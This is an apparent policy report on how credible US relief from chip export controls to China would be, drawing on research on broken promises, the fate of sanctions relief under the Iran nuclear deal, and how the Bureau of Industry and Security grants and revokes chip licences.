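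In the central case of the break-even calculation, China gains only if relief lasts more than 4.5 years on average, and one presidential transition can greatly reduce how long it lasts. If the risk of revocation is only 10% in an ordinary year, but each new presidential term brings an even chance that relief ends, relief that began in January 2027 would last about four years on average, too short for China to gain. It would have a 33% chance of lasting four years.

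### Whether voters punish broken promises

Michael Tomz tested for audience costs with survey experiments in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He asked more than a thousand American adults to imagine that one country had invaded another. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that he threatened to push the invader back and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, although the invader got its way in both versions. The gap was wider when the president escalated before backing down.

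Respondents in such an experiment see one inconsistency and have little else to consider. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) looked for the same effect in real crises after 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any sign of it. Leaders rarely made threats so clear that they could not back down. They warned of "grave consequences" and left loopholes. The public cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched an earlier statement. The paper found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

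Defenders of the theory reply that if audience costs are high, sensible leaders avoid bluffs that would incur them, so the punishment will seldom appear in the historical record. Snyder and Borghard tried to address this problem by tracing what leaders and their opponents thought during each crisis. They concluded that authoritarian governments often did not interpret democratic politics as the theory requires, which matters because an audience cost adds no credibility if the other side doesn't notice it.

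Stephen Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014) is closer to the case of chip relief because it concerns trade agreements. In his survey experiment, learning that a trade policy would break an agreement mostly changed the opinions of people without strong views on trade. If this carries over, a president who stopped chip sales to China would face little anger from voters who had opposed them, and might even win their approval. Chip companies and their investors would be the most likely to object.

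A president can also weaken an audience cost in advance by wording his promise vaguely. If he offers relief "consistent with national security", he can later claim that the promise always allowed him to withdraw it. Beijing would need specific terms, such as named chips, quantities and dates, for American voters to be able to recognise a breach and punish it.

### When compliance does not end the pressure

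A separate body of research deals with promises made to adversaries under pressure. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much of Cold War strategic theory, wrote that a threat works only if its target can avoid the harm by giving way: "The pain and suffering have to appear contingent on his behavior." For example, if a mugger intends to shoot either way, his victim has no reason to hand over a wallet.

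Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) developed this point into a theory. He calls the promise to withhold or end a punishment "coercive assurance", and distinguishes it from an inducement, which is an extra reward. Coercers face an "assurance dilemma", because what they do to strengthen a threat often weakens the assurance. A president may rally Congress behind sanctions to make them more frightening, then find that Congress won't let him lift them. After Russia's interference in the 2016 election, Congress passed a law restricting the president's power to lift sanctions on Moscow.

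Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argued in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that the credibility of an assurance depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. A more powerful state can make more believable threats, but less stops it from punishing a target that has complied. In their survey experiments, a reputation for breaking past bargains made new assurances less credible. By this reasoning, the American lead in chips makes Washington's pressure more effective but its promise of relief harder to believe.

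Pauly gives three reasons why a government may expect punishment even if it complies, and all of them could apply to chip relief. One is that the same punishment is tied to several demands. South Africa's leaders saw little point in making concessions on their nuclear programme in the 1980s, because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues, until Congress passed broad anti-apartheid sanctions. US controls on China likewise serve several purposes, including slowing its military modernisation, penalising human rights abuses and preserving an American lead in AI, so a compute limit would not satisfy all of them.

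A deal can also break down over a dispute it didn't cover. In 2023 Iran released five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its oil revenue, which was moved to accounts in Qatar. Hamas, which Iran supports, then attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly lead Washington to freeze chip licences, even if China were meeting its compute limit.

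Another reason is that someone outside the bargain, whom Pauly calls a "spoiler", can impose the punishment. In the chip case, the spoilers include Congress and the allied governments that control chipmaking equipment. Relief from Washington would be worth less if the Netherlands or Japan kept their own restrictions, or if Congress attached new ones to the NDAA. The coercer can remedy this by showing that it controls the spoilers. A president would show control of Congress most clearly by winning a vote there.

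The last reason is that complying can reveal something damaging. Saddam Hussein's government destroyed its banned weapons programmes in the 1990s but tended to admit only what it thought inspectors already knew. Saddam had told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". A compute limit would require China to declare its chips, some of which may have arrived in breach of US controls. American investigators could use the declaration to trace the buyers and suppliers, and Washington could then add them to the Entity List. Pauly proposes that the coercer share what it already knows. Washington could also commit in writing not to penalise past chip purchases that China declared.

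These methods can produce an agreement without making it last. In 2003 the United States and Britain persuaded Libya's Muammar Qaddafi to give up his nuclear programme, partly by showing him how much they already knew about it. Eight years later, their air forces helped topple him.

Chip relief also fits the theory imperfectly. Washington adopted its export controls with the stated aim of keeping certain capabilities out of Chinese hands, not to extract a compute limit. A president can offer to end the controls in return for compliance if Chinese leaders regard them as a punishment. But if those leaders think the controls are meant to hold China back, no concession removes the motive, and each improvement in Chinese chips gives Washington a new reason to tighten them.

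### What the same research implies about China's promises

Leeds and colleagues found that non-democracies were more likely to break alliances when a new leader drew power from a different social base. China has had no such change since 1949, because every leader has come from the same party, and Xi Jinping has faced no presidential term limit since 2018. Elections therefore pose little risk to a Chinese promise, while a new US president who opposes an American promise could take office within two years.

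A promise from Xi would depend more heavily on Xi himself. In Cowhey's terms, China has fewer institutions that must agree to a reversal, and it is less open. No independent legislature or court could stop Xi from abandoning a compute limit, and foreigners would see little of the debate beforehand. His eventual successor might also bring in people with other priorities. Inspections of data centres would partly make up for the lack of openness, but they could only detect a breach, not prevent one.

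Audience costs may exist in China too. Statistical work on military disputes suggests that most autocracies generate them about as well as democracies do, provided that elites can coordinate to punish the leader and foreigners can see that the leader runs this risk. Both conditions look weaker under Xi than under the more collective leadership before him. China also has its own version of ratification. Putnam noted that the bodies whose consent matters need not be democratic, citing the Japanese military's special role in approving a naval treaty in 1930. Chinese ministries, chipmakers and the armed forces could all obstruct a compute limit that Xi had accepted.

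### A promise to a rival, with and without Congress

Alliance research probably overstates how reliable American chip relief would be. Allies usually share an enemy, so keeping the promise serves both sides. Alliances that democracies formed with each other between 1815 and 2003 were also more likely to require only consultation, and their defence pacts more often limited when members had to fight. Democracies' good record of keeping promises may therefore be partly due to promising less.

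An alliance also usually rests on a treaty, so researchers can record when a state abandons it early or fails to do what it requires. BIS can revoke a chip licence without breaking any treaty, so a database of treaty violations would not include the revocation. The high compliance rates in the alliance studies therefore apply to a stricter kind of promise than the one Washington has been making on chips.

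The division of powers can even work against relief. Cowhey's argument implies that American commitments last because Congress and the president must both agree to undo them. But ECRA, the existing statute, gives the executive wide discretion to restrict chip exports, and that discretion is hard to remove for the same reason that a law guaranteeing relief would be hard to repeal.

This is why it matters whether Congress approved the bargain. In the earlier example, Congress would accept relief up to 60. A president acting alone could offer 70, which would appeal more to Beijing, but Congress would not support the last 10 points. Legislators could attack that extra relief through the defence bill or by making chip sales an election issue, and the next president could remove it alone. If Congress had enacted relief at 55, opponents would need a new law to repeal it, and a sympathetic president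 could veto that law.

A vote in Congress does not guarantee that a US promise will last. US tariffs on Chinese goods rose in 2018 despite China's permanent trade status. Executive action can also survive a change of president. Carter freed oil prices by executive action, and Ronald Reagan, his Republican successor, completed the change early because he favoured it. Barack Obama adopted the nuclear agreement with Iran without Senate approval as a treaty, and his successor did not support it. Chip relief would need support from the people likely to govern after Trump.

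## Sanctions relief under the Iran nuclear deal, 2015–2018

Obama's 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the closest modern test of the chip bargain. Iran accepted measurable limits on a sensitive technology, inspectors checked them, and the president granted relief from sanctions on his own authority. The relief began in January 2016. Donald Trump ended it in May 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying.

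### What each side promised

Iran reached the deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union (EU) in Vienna on July 14, 2015. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) limited Iran's enrichment of uranium, which makes fuel for reactors and, at much higher concentrations, material for bombs. For ten years Iran would keep no more than 5,060 centrifuges at its main enrichment plant. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kg of the enriched material. Iran also agreed to stop enrichment at a second site and to rebuild a reactor so that it could not produce weapons-grade plutonium.

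Iran had to act before it received most of the relief. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, took some 13,000 centrifuges out of service and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, confirmed these steps on January 16, 2016, and that relief began the same day.

The EU promised to "terminate" its main economic sanctions, but the United States promised only to "cease the application" of its own. Eight years later, after two more presidential elections, the US government was to seek legislation to end some of them.

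Most of the American relief concerned secondary sanctions, which threaten foreign companies with losing access to the US economy if they do business with Iran. Obama had imposed some of these by executive order, and he revoked all or part of five such orders. Congress had written others into law, and Obama could not repeal those, so he used the temporary waivers that the laws allowed. *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (Katzman, Kerr and Heitshusen, 2018) lists waiver periods of 120 days for the law aimed at banks dealing with Iran's central bank and about six months for three others. These were shorter than the annual waivers that had unsettled China's trade in the 1990s. A president who opposed the deal could end much of the relief by not renewing the waivers.

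### A deal that Congress could reject but did not endorse

In a November 2015 letter quoted by Lawfare, the State Department told a congressman that the deal was "not a treaty or an executive agreement, and is not a signed document". The department described the deal's contents as political commitments. A government can leave such a commitment at any time without breaking international law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*. European diplomats argued that a UN Security Council resolution endorsing the deal had made it binding. Even if they were right, US law allowed the president to restore the sanctions.

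The *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (U.S. Congress, 2015), enacted two months before the deal was done, gave Congress 60 days to review the text. Relief could go ahead if Congress approved the deal or did nothing. To stop it, Congress had to enact a resolution of disapproval, which Obama could veto. He needed only 34 senators to sustain a veto, whereas a treaty would have needed 67 votes in favour if every senator voted.

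The House voted 269 to 162 against a bill to approve the deal. In the Senate, 58 members voted to advance a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 needed. Majorities in both houses opposed the deal, which in Putnam's terms put it outside the set of agreements Congress would ratify, but the review law allowed it to take effect anyway.

In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Some law professors disputed this, but Opinio Juris' *State Department Confirms that Senators Rubio and Cotton were Right* (2015) argued that the State Department's November letter settled the dispute in the senators' favour.

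### Why relief disappointed before the withdrawal

Iran benefited at first. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2018) credits the relief with restoring oil exports to nearly their earlier level and with economic growth of about 7% a year. Iran could sell oil one cargo at a time, so buyers risked little if the sanctions returned, but projects that needed years to pay off attracted much less money.

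Large banks were especially reluctant to handle Iranian business. The French bank BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay $8.9 billion for breaking US sanctions on Iran, Sudan and Cuba. When Secretary of State John Kerry encouraged European bankers to handle legitimate Iranian business in May 2016, HSBC's chief legal officer replied publicly that his bank had no intention of doing so. Banks feared that sanctions relief would be revoked, but they also had other reasons. American banks still could not process most Iranian payments, and foreign banks worried about money laundering and hidden ownership by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which remained under US sanctions.

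Official guidance did little to calm the fear of revocation. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, promised in its *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016) not to punish companies for legitimate business done while the relief lasted. However, the deal did not protect contracts still running when sanctions returned. The law firm Steptoe noted in *OFAC Sets Out 180-Day Wind-Down Period if Iran Sanctions Snap Back* that many had seen little assurance of any time to wind down, which made entering Iran riskier. OFAC did not specify a 180-day wind-down period until December 2016, a month after the election of Trump, who had campaigned against the deal.

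The French oil company Total signed a contract in July 2017 to develop part of a giant gas field in Iran, at a cost of nearly $5 billion. By the following May it had spent less than €40 million. American banks took part in more than 90% of Total's financing, so it could not risk staying once the sanctions returned.

Aircraft are the nearest parallel to chips, because sellers needed a US licence even for many European planes containing American parts. OFAC considered each sale separately (OFAC 2016). A licence to sell a part covered its insurance during delivery, but an American insurer needed further permission to cover it over the following years. Iran Air ordered 200 aircraft from Airbus, Boeing and the turboprop maker ATR. It received 16, none from Boeing.

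The break-even calculation treats the value of relief, *v*, and its duration, *L*, as separate. Iran's experience suggests that doubts about how long relief will last also reduce its value, because companies do less business when they expect to lose permission for it. Relief that looks temporary therefore has to last longer to be worth accepting.

### The withdrawal and the return of sanctions

The review law required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that the relief was proportionate to what Iran had done. In October 2017 Trump refused to certify that the relief was proportionate. This allowed Congress to restore the sanctions through a fast procedure that did not require 60 votes in the Senate, but Congress did not use it.

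In January 2018 Trump renewed the sanctions waivers for the last time. He demanded immediate inspections at any site, an end to the expiry dates on Iran's nuclear limits, and severe sanctions over its missiles. He also objected to Iran's support for armed groups abroad. Iran could not meet these demands by complying with the 2015 deal.

Iran's compliance was not seriously in dispute. Katzman and colleagues recount that every IAEA report since the relief began had documented it. Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, twice exceeded the agreed 130 tonnes, and each time Iran exported the surplus. Seven weeks before the US withdrawal, a senior State Department official confirmed that Iran was complying.

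Trump announced the withdrawal on May 8, 2018, four days before the 120-day waiver expired. According to the Atlantic Council's *A Road Map of the Re-Imposed Sanctions* (2019), the State Department and the Treasury revoked both licences and waivers, and gave companies until August 6 or November 4 to wind down, depending on the type of business. On November 5 Washington restored the remaining sanctions and targeted more than 700 people, organisations, ships and aircraft. The relief had lasted less than three years, including the wind-down.

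Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in the spring of 2018 to less than 500,000 by the summer of 2019. Its currency lost more than half its market value during 2018. The Congressional Research Service (2018) noted that major companies were leaving the country by the end of that year.

Iran kept to the nuclear limits for about a year after Trump's announcement, then began to break them in stages. Katzman (2019) attributed this partly to the economic damage. By April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, far above any level it had reached before the deal. It could restart quickly because the deal had let it keep its surplus centrifuges in storage under IAEA monitoring. Under a compute limit, China would have no such reserve if the chips and data centres it gave up had never been built.

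### Europe's attempt to keep trade alive

Britain, France and Germany wanted to preserve the deal, but they could not make their companies trade with Iran. In August 2018 the EU banned European firms from complying with the reimposed US sanctions. Most large firms left Iran anyway, because the American market was worth far more to them. The ban was hard to enforce because firms could give commercial reasons for leaving.

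In January 2019 the three governments set up a company called INSTEX to let trade continue without sending money to or from Iran. A European importer of Iranian goods would pay a European exporter to Iran, and the exporter's Iranian customer would pay the Iranian seller. This required roughly equal trade in both directions, but without oil Iran sold Europe little. INSTEX also began with food and medicine, which US sanctions already largely exempted. It completed one transaction, a 2020 shipment of medical goods worth about €500,000, and its owners closed it in 2023.

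Beijing could face the same difficulty if the United States withdrew its relief and China turned to other countries instead. US export controls also cover many foreign-made chips and machines that depend on American technology, and the companies that make them have American customers and suppliers they could lose.

### Would congressional consent have saved the deal?

Critics argued that Obama had promised more than a president could deliver. The U.S. Senate's *SRES 251*, a resolution opponents proposed in 2015, held that the deal could override the sanctions laws only if the Senate ratified it as a treaty or Congress passed new legislation. Testimony published by FDD (2018), a Washington think tank critical of the deal, quoted an earlier warning that the next president would have a legal right to scrap it. If Congress had repealed its sanctions in 2015, they would not have returned when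 the waivers ended.

Defenders of the deal can reply that a president determined to restore sanctions had other ways to do it. Trump's August 2018 sanctions order relied on a national emergency over Iran that President Clinton had declared in 1995 and presidents had renewed every year since. A treaty might not have stopped him either. Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan and George W. Bush ended a missile treaty with Russia, both without a vote in Congress, and the legal challenges failed.

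The defenders are right that a treaty alone would probably not have preserved the sanctions relief. Congress would also have had to restrict the president's emergency powers over Iran, and a House that rejected the deal by more than 100 votes would not have done so. But the critics reasonably argue that to win a vote, Obama would have needed a deal that many Republicans could support, and some of them would then have had a reason to defend it against Trump. Congress's failure to restore the sanctions in 2017 suggests that even legislators who disliked the deal were less eager to end it than Trump was. A chip deal with support from both parties in Congress would therefore be safer, but BIS could still withdraw the relief unless the law also limited its discretion.

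### Iran's demand for guarantees

President Biden took office in 2021 intending to rejoin the deal. In the talks, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again. American officials replied that no president could bind his successor. Biden offered to stay in the deal as long as Iran complied, a promise that covered only his own time in office. In February 2022 Iran's foreign minister suggested that Congress could at least issue a political statement of support. The talks stalled later that year, partly over an IAEA investigation into undeclared nuclear sites, and Biden left Trump's sanctions in place.

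American relief for Iran in 2026 was even shorter. In June, after a war that began in late February and a ceasefire in April, the two governments agreed a memorandum that would waive sanctions but not end them permanently, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said the administration could lift sanctions temporarily without going to Congress. On June 22 OFAC authorised sales of Iranian oil for two months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026). OFAC revoked that permission after 15 days, on July 7, in its *Issuance of Amended Iran-related General License* (2026). Iran had by then resumed firing on ships in the Strait of Hormuz amid a dispute over access to its frozen funds, so the revocation was not simply American bad faith. By November Vance was trying to arrange a new ceasefire and nuclear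 talks through mediators, according to Aydogan's *Vice President Vance leads quiet push for new US-Iran deal* (2026).

### How chip relief differs

Iran mainly gained permission to trade, and much of that trade stopped when the permission ended. China would keep any chips that had already arrived and could use them for years. Iran Air also kept the 16 aircraft it had received, but sanctions made it harder to buy parts and maintenance for them. Chips need less upkeep, although Nvidia could stop supplying replacements and software updates.

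Chip relief also needs far fewer participants than Iran's sanctions relief, which depended on banks, insurers, shipping lines and manufacturers all deciding to return. A chip sale can go ahead once one American supplier and a Chinese buyer have their governments' permission, so China could receive most of the benefit sooner. But one supplier can also withhold the chips, as Nvidia did when it halted licensed sales in November 2026.

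China can retaliate on a much larger scale than Iran could. The United States bought almost nothing from Iran in 2018, so Tehran had little trade to cut off. China processes most of the world's rare earths, metals that American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need, and could restrict them within weeks. A president considering withdrawing chip relief would have to expect immediate economic harm at home, a risk Trump could largely ignore when he left the Iran deal. The threat would protect China best while American manufacturers still lacked other suppliers.

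## How US export licences are granted, changed and revoked, 2018–2024

A president could withdraw chip relief with few legal obstacles. Most of the present arrangement dates from August 2018, when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) as part of the annual defence bill. The previous export statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had since used emergency powers to keep the regulations in force. ECRA gave the regulations a permanent basis and left the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) with nearly all the discretion it had before.

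### How a chip comes under control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Commerce Control List. Each entry describes a type of product, often by its technical performance, and identifies the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added entry 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers containing them. The new controls also covered chips made abroad with certain American technology, so Nvidia could not avoid them by shipping directly from its manufacturer in Taiwan.

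A weaker chip may still need a licence because of how the buyer will use it. The 2022 rule restricted many products bound for a Chinese "supercomputer", meaning a system that can perform at least 100 million billion high-precision calculations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. A supplier could therefore breach the rule by selling unrestricted chips to a Chinese company that it knew planned to install too many of them in one hall. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Tencent had very likely broken this restriction with its H20 chips, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

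An export can also require a licence because the buyer is on the Entity List. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decide who is on the list. They can add a company by majority vote, but removing one requires a unanimous vote. A single department can therefore keep a Chinese company on the list even if all the others want to remove it, unless the president intervenes.

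### Who reviews an application

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refers a licence application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State within nine days of registering it. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, part 750 of the Export Administration Regulations, gives them 30 days to recommend approval or denial. BIS treats a department that misses the deadline as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the dispute can pass through three interagency committees and then reach the president.

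Officials are supposed to resolve every application or refer it to the president within 90 days. But the 90 days don't include time they spend investigating the buyer, seeking assurances from a foreign government or waiting for the applicant to answer questions. The Wire China reported in 2025 that approvals had stopped, leaving tens of thousands of applications pending. An administration can therefore withhold promised relief by leaving applications undecided rather than refusing them.

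Besides a presumption of denial and case-by-case review, the regulations use a presumption of approval, under which officials grant the licence unless they find a strong reason not to. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the rules after October 2023 meant that BIS would probably refuse a sale of Nvidia's H100 to China or to a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba in Saudi Arabia. It would probably approve a sale to a French company's subsidiary there, and would consider a sale to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany case by case.

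A successful applicant usually receives a four-year licence, which limits the quantity and value of the goods and names the buyer and the permitted use. BIS can approve a longer term, for example for a long project, and can attach conditions, such as regular reports from the buyer. In 2025 the administration went further and sought a share of Nvidia's revenue in return for licences, though the legality of this arrangement is disputed.

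A standard licence would expire before the 4.5-year break-even point even if nobody revoked it. If BIS issued one in January 2027, the next president's administration would decide whether to renew it.

### Revocation without a breach

Section 750.8 of the EAR makes every licence subject to "revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice". If the goods are already at sea, BIS can order the carrier to bring them back or unload them at a port on the way.

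Before 2011 the same section allowed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to revoke a licence when it knew that someone had broken the regulations or was about to. BIS's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011) deleted that condition. BIS explained that the United States might later have a reason to stop a transaction it had licensed, "including a foreign policy interest". BIS called the change a clarification, but it means that a Chinese buyer can obey every term of a licence and still not be protected from revocation.

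BIS used this power in May 2024 to revoke licences that had allowed Intel and Qualcomm to supply chips for Huawei's laptops and phones. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019. The revocations took effect immediately. Republican legislators had complained a few weeks earlier, after Huawei launched a laptop with an Intel AI processor. BIS did not announce any breach by either supplier.

A company that loses a licence has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, he must decide within "a reasonable time", and his decision is final. The revocation stays in force during the appeal unless he agrees to pause it. Applicants get better treatment, since BIS must explain its reasons and allow 20 days for a reply before it refuses a licence.

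### Rules without consultation and little review in court

Most US agencies must publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and then wait 30 days before the final rule takes effect. Companies can ask a court to strike down a rule that an agency has not reasonably justified. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of ECRA, exempts export controls from both the rulemaking steps and this court review. The president must tell one Senate committee and one House committee in advance about changes to the EAR, but neither committee can block them.

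The old export statute contained a similar exemption, but it also stated that Congress wanted BIS to propose new controls for public comment where practicable, according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*. ECRA's procedure section has no such statement. BIS now often issues an "interim final rule", which can take effect before the agency has read any comments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defends this practice, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and components. The argument is reasonable, since any warning of a new restriction encourages a rush of orders. For the same reason, Beijing should not expect much warning before BIS withdraws relief. The exemption also helps an administration that wants to grant relief, by letting it act before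 opponents organise.

Courts can still consider whether officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their legal powers, but these claims are hard to win. In 2022 a federal appeals court declined to suspend the Entity List designation of Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang. By contrast, in 2021 a judge blocked the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi's inclusion on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military. Xiaomi could argue that the Pentagon's reasoning was inadequate. This is an ordinary ground for challenging an agency's decision, but ECRA denies it to companies on the Entity List.

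### The letters of August 2022

BIS can restrict a sale even faster by sending an "is-informed" letter. An exporter needs a licence once BIS has informed it of an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a prohibited user or use. The deputy assistant secretary for export administration can send the notice or direct someone else to. The 2022 rule allowed oral notice if written notice followed within two working days.

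On August 26, 2022, such a letter told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China, including Hong Kong, or to Russia. The requirement took effect immediately and covered future chips of similar performance, according to Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) identified the legal basis as section 744.21 of the EAR, which restricts exports for military use. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, received a similar notice.

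BIS did not publish the letters. The public learned of them on August 31 because both companies had to inform their shareholders, and Nvidia disclosed that it might lose up to $400 million in sales, as Fortune (2022) reported. A privately owned supplier might have told only its customers. ECRA's requirement to notify Congress applies to amendments to the regulations, so it does not appear to cover a letter to one company.

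The government soon eased the restriction. Nvidia had warned that the letter might delay completion of the H100 because some of the work depended on its operations in China. By September 1, officials had allowed that work to continue and had let Nvidia support American users of the A100 until March 2023, according to a company filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022).

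The Wire China's account, based on interviews with current and former officials, suggests why BIS did not wait for a public rule. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands were moving slowly and Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi then visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises. A former official said these had created an "enabling environment" for the controls but were not the reason for them.

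BIS issued the public rule on October 7, six weeks after the letter to Nvidia. The letters had bound only the companies that received them, while the rule applied to every exporter.

### How Nvidia met the 2022 limits and lost the sales anyway

Under the October 2022 rule, exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it reached limits on both processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. BIS measured processing power by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip could perform each second by the number of bits in each operation, and set the limit at 4,800. The A100 can perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992. The limit for data exchange was 600 gigabytes a second. This speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly share their results.

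BIS would presume denial of licence applications for chips above both limits, although it expected the new chip controls to generate about 1,600 extra applications a year. Goods already in transit on October 7 had a month to arrive. Earlier purchases kept much of their value because suppliers could still repair and update lawfully exported chips, unless the chips were in a restricted supercomputer.

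Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections. Their processing scores did not change.

| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence needed under the 2022 limits | Licence needed under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
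| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |

The A800 and H800 were legal for about a year. On October 17, 2023, BIS announced that it would drop connection speed from its test because it believed chips like these could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. Any data-centre chip with a score of at least 4,800 would need a licence. So would one with a score of at least 1,600 if its score divided by its area in square millimetres was 5.92 or more. BIS intended this "performance density" test to stop Chinese buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several smaller, equally advanced ones.

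One person told The Wire China that the Commerce Department had proposed a looser rule that would let Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the other three departments and the White House refused.

The new rule was due to take effect on November 17. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was hurrying to deliver some 2024 orders before then and might have to cancel up to $5 billion of Chinese business, according to Fortune (2023). But on October 23, six days into the promised month, the government told Nvidia that the controls on its most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). By comparison, when Trump restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, companies had at least 90 days to wind down their business.

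Nvidia's data-centre sales to China "declined significantly" in the quarter that ended in January 2024, according to its *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary*. The company then developed the H20, which had a processing score of 2,368 and a density low enough to fall outside the 2023 limits. The government restricted the chip by direct notice in April 2025.

It would be unfair to call the 2023 change a broken promise. BIS had asked in the 2022 rule whether it should control a wider range of chips, and CSET noted that the administration expected to update its rules every year. Chinese companies could also keep using the A800s and H800s they had received, although they now needed a licence to transfer them to another Chinese company. But Nvidia had designed both chips to meet a published limit, and meeting it gave the company no lasting right to sell them. A Chinese company planning to add identical chips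 to a data centre over several years would have ended up with an unfinished system.

### Which forms of relief are easiest to undo

The table ranks five forms of relief from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Form of relief | How it would end | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Non-enforcement | Officials begin to enforce the existing rule | None |
| Individual licence | BIS notifies the licence holder, or the licence expires | None required before revocation |
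| Suspended rule | The suspension expires, or BIS restores the rule early | A known end date, but BIS may act sooner |
| Published licence exception | BIS amends the regulations or restricts a company by letter | Two congressional committees hear of an amendment first |
| Statute | Congress changes the law, or officials use a power it left untouched | Usually a public debate, if Congress acts |

Non-enforcement comes first because officials can end it without a formal decision. It is also the only form of relief that leaves past sales illegal. A supplier that trusted an official's private assurance in 2027 could face penalties from the next administration for everything it had shipped. A licence makes sales lawful while it lasts, provided the exporter applied truthfully and kept to the terms.

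Suspending a rule helps every company the rule covers, including those that would never have obtained a licence. BIS would normally have to publish another rule to end the suspension early, but the restriction returns automatically on the end date unless officials act, as the affiliates rule would after its current suspension. A licence exception, which lets companies export without applying for individual licences, continues until officials act to remove it, so a dispute between departments would leave the relief in place.

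That advantage depends on how BIS writes the exception. In 2023 it created one for chips just below the main limits, but an exporter selling to China had to notify the government and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it still needed a licence. The eCFR's *Protective administrative measures* also allows BIS to revise, suspend or revoke any licence exception.

Even companies from allied countries can lose standing permission. In August 2025 BIS announced that Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea would need individual licences to send equipment to their own chip plants in China. A general authorisation had previously covered these shipments.

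BIS controls the first four forms of relief, so replacing a licence with an exception would give Beijing only modest extra protection. A statute would give it much more if it restricted both is-informed letters and additions to the Entity List.

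## The diffusion rule, the H20 ban and the revenue-share licences, January–August 2025

US officials used most of these powers in the first eight months of 2025. They abandoned one chip rule two days before companies had to comply with it, stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April and agreed in July to let them resume. They also cut China off from chip-design software for a little over a month. In August President Trump asked Nvidia and AMD for a share of their Chinese revenue.

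### The diffusion rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that sorted the world into three tiers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 18 allies, including Japan and the United Kingdom, were exempt from the new limits, about 120 countries faced caps on the chips they could buy, and adversaries such as China and Russia could buy none. The rule also introduced a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

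China already faced strict controls, so the rule would have affected it mainly through caps on middle-tier countries such as Malaysia. The caps would have limited the computing power that Chinese companies could rent in those countries and the number of chips that smugglers could divert.

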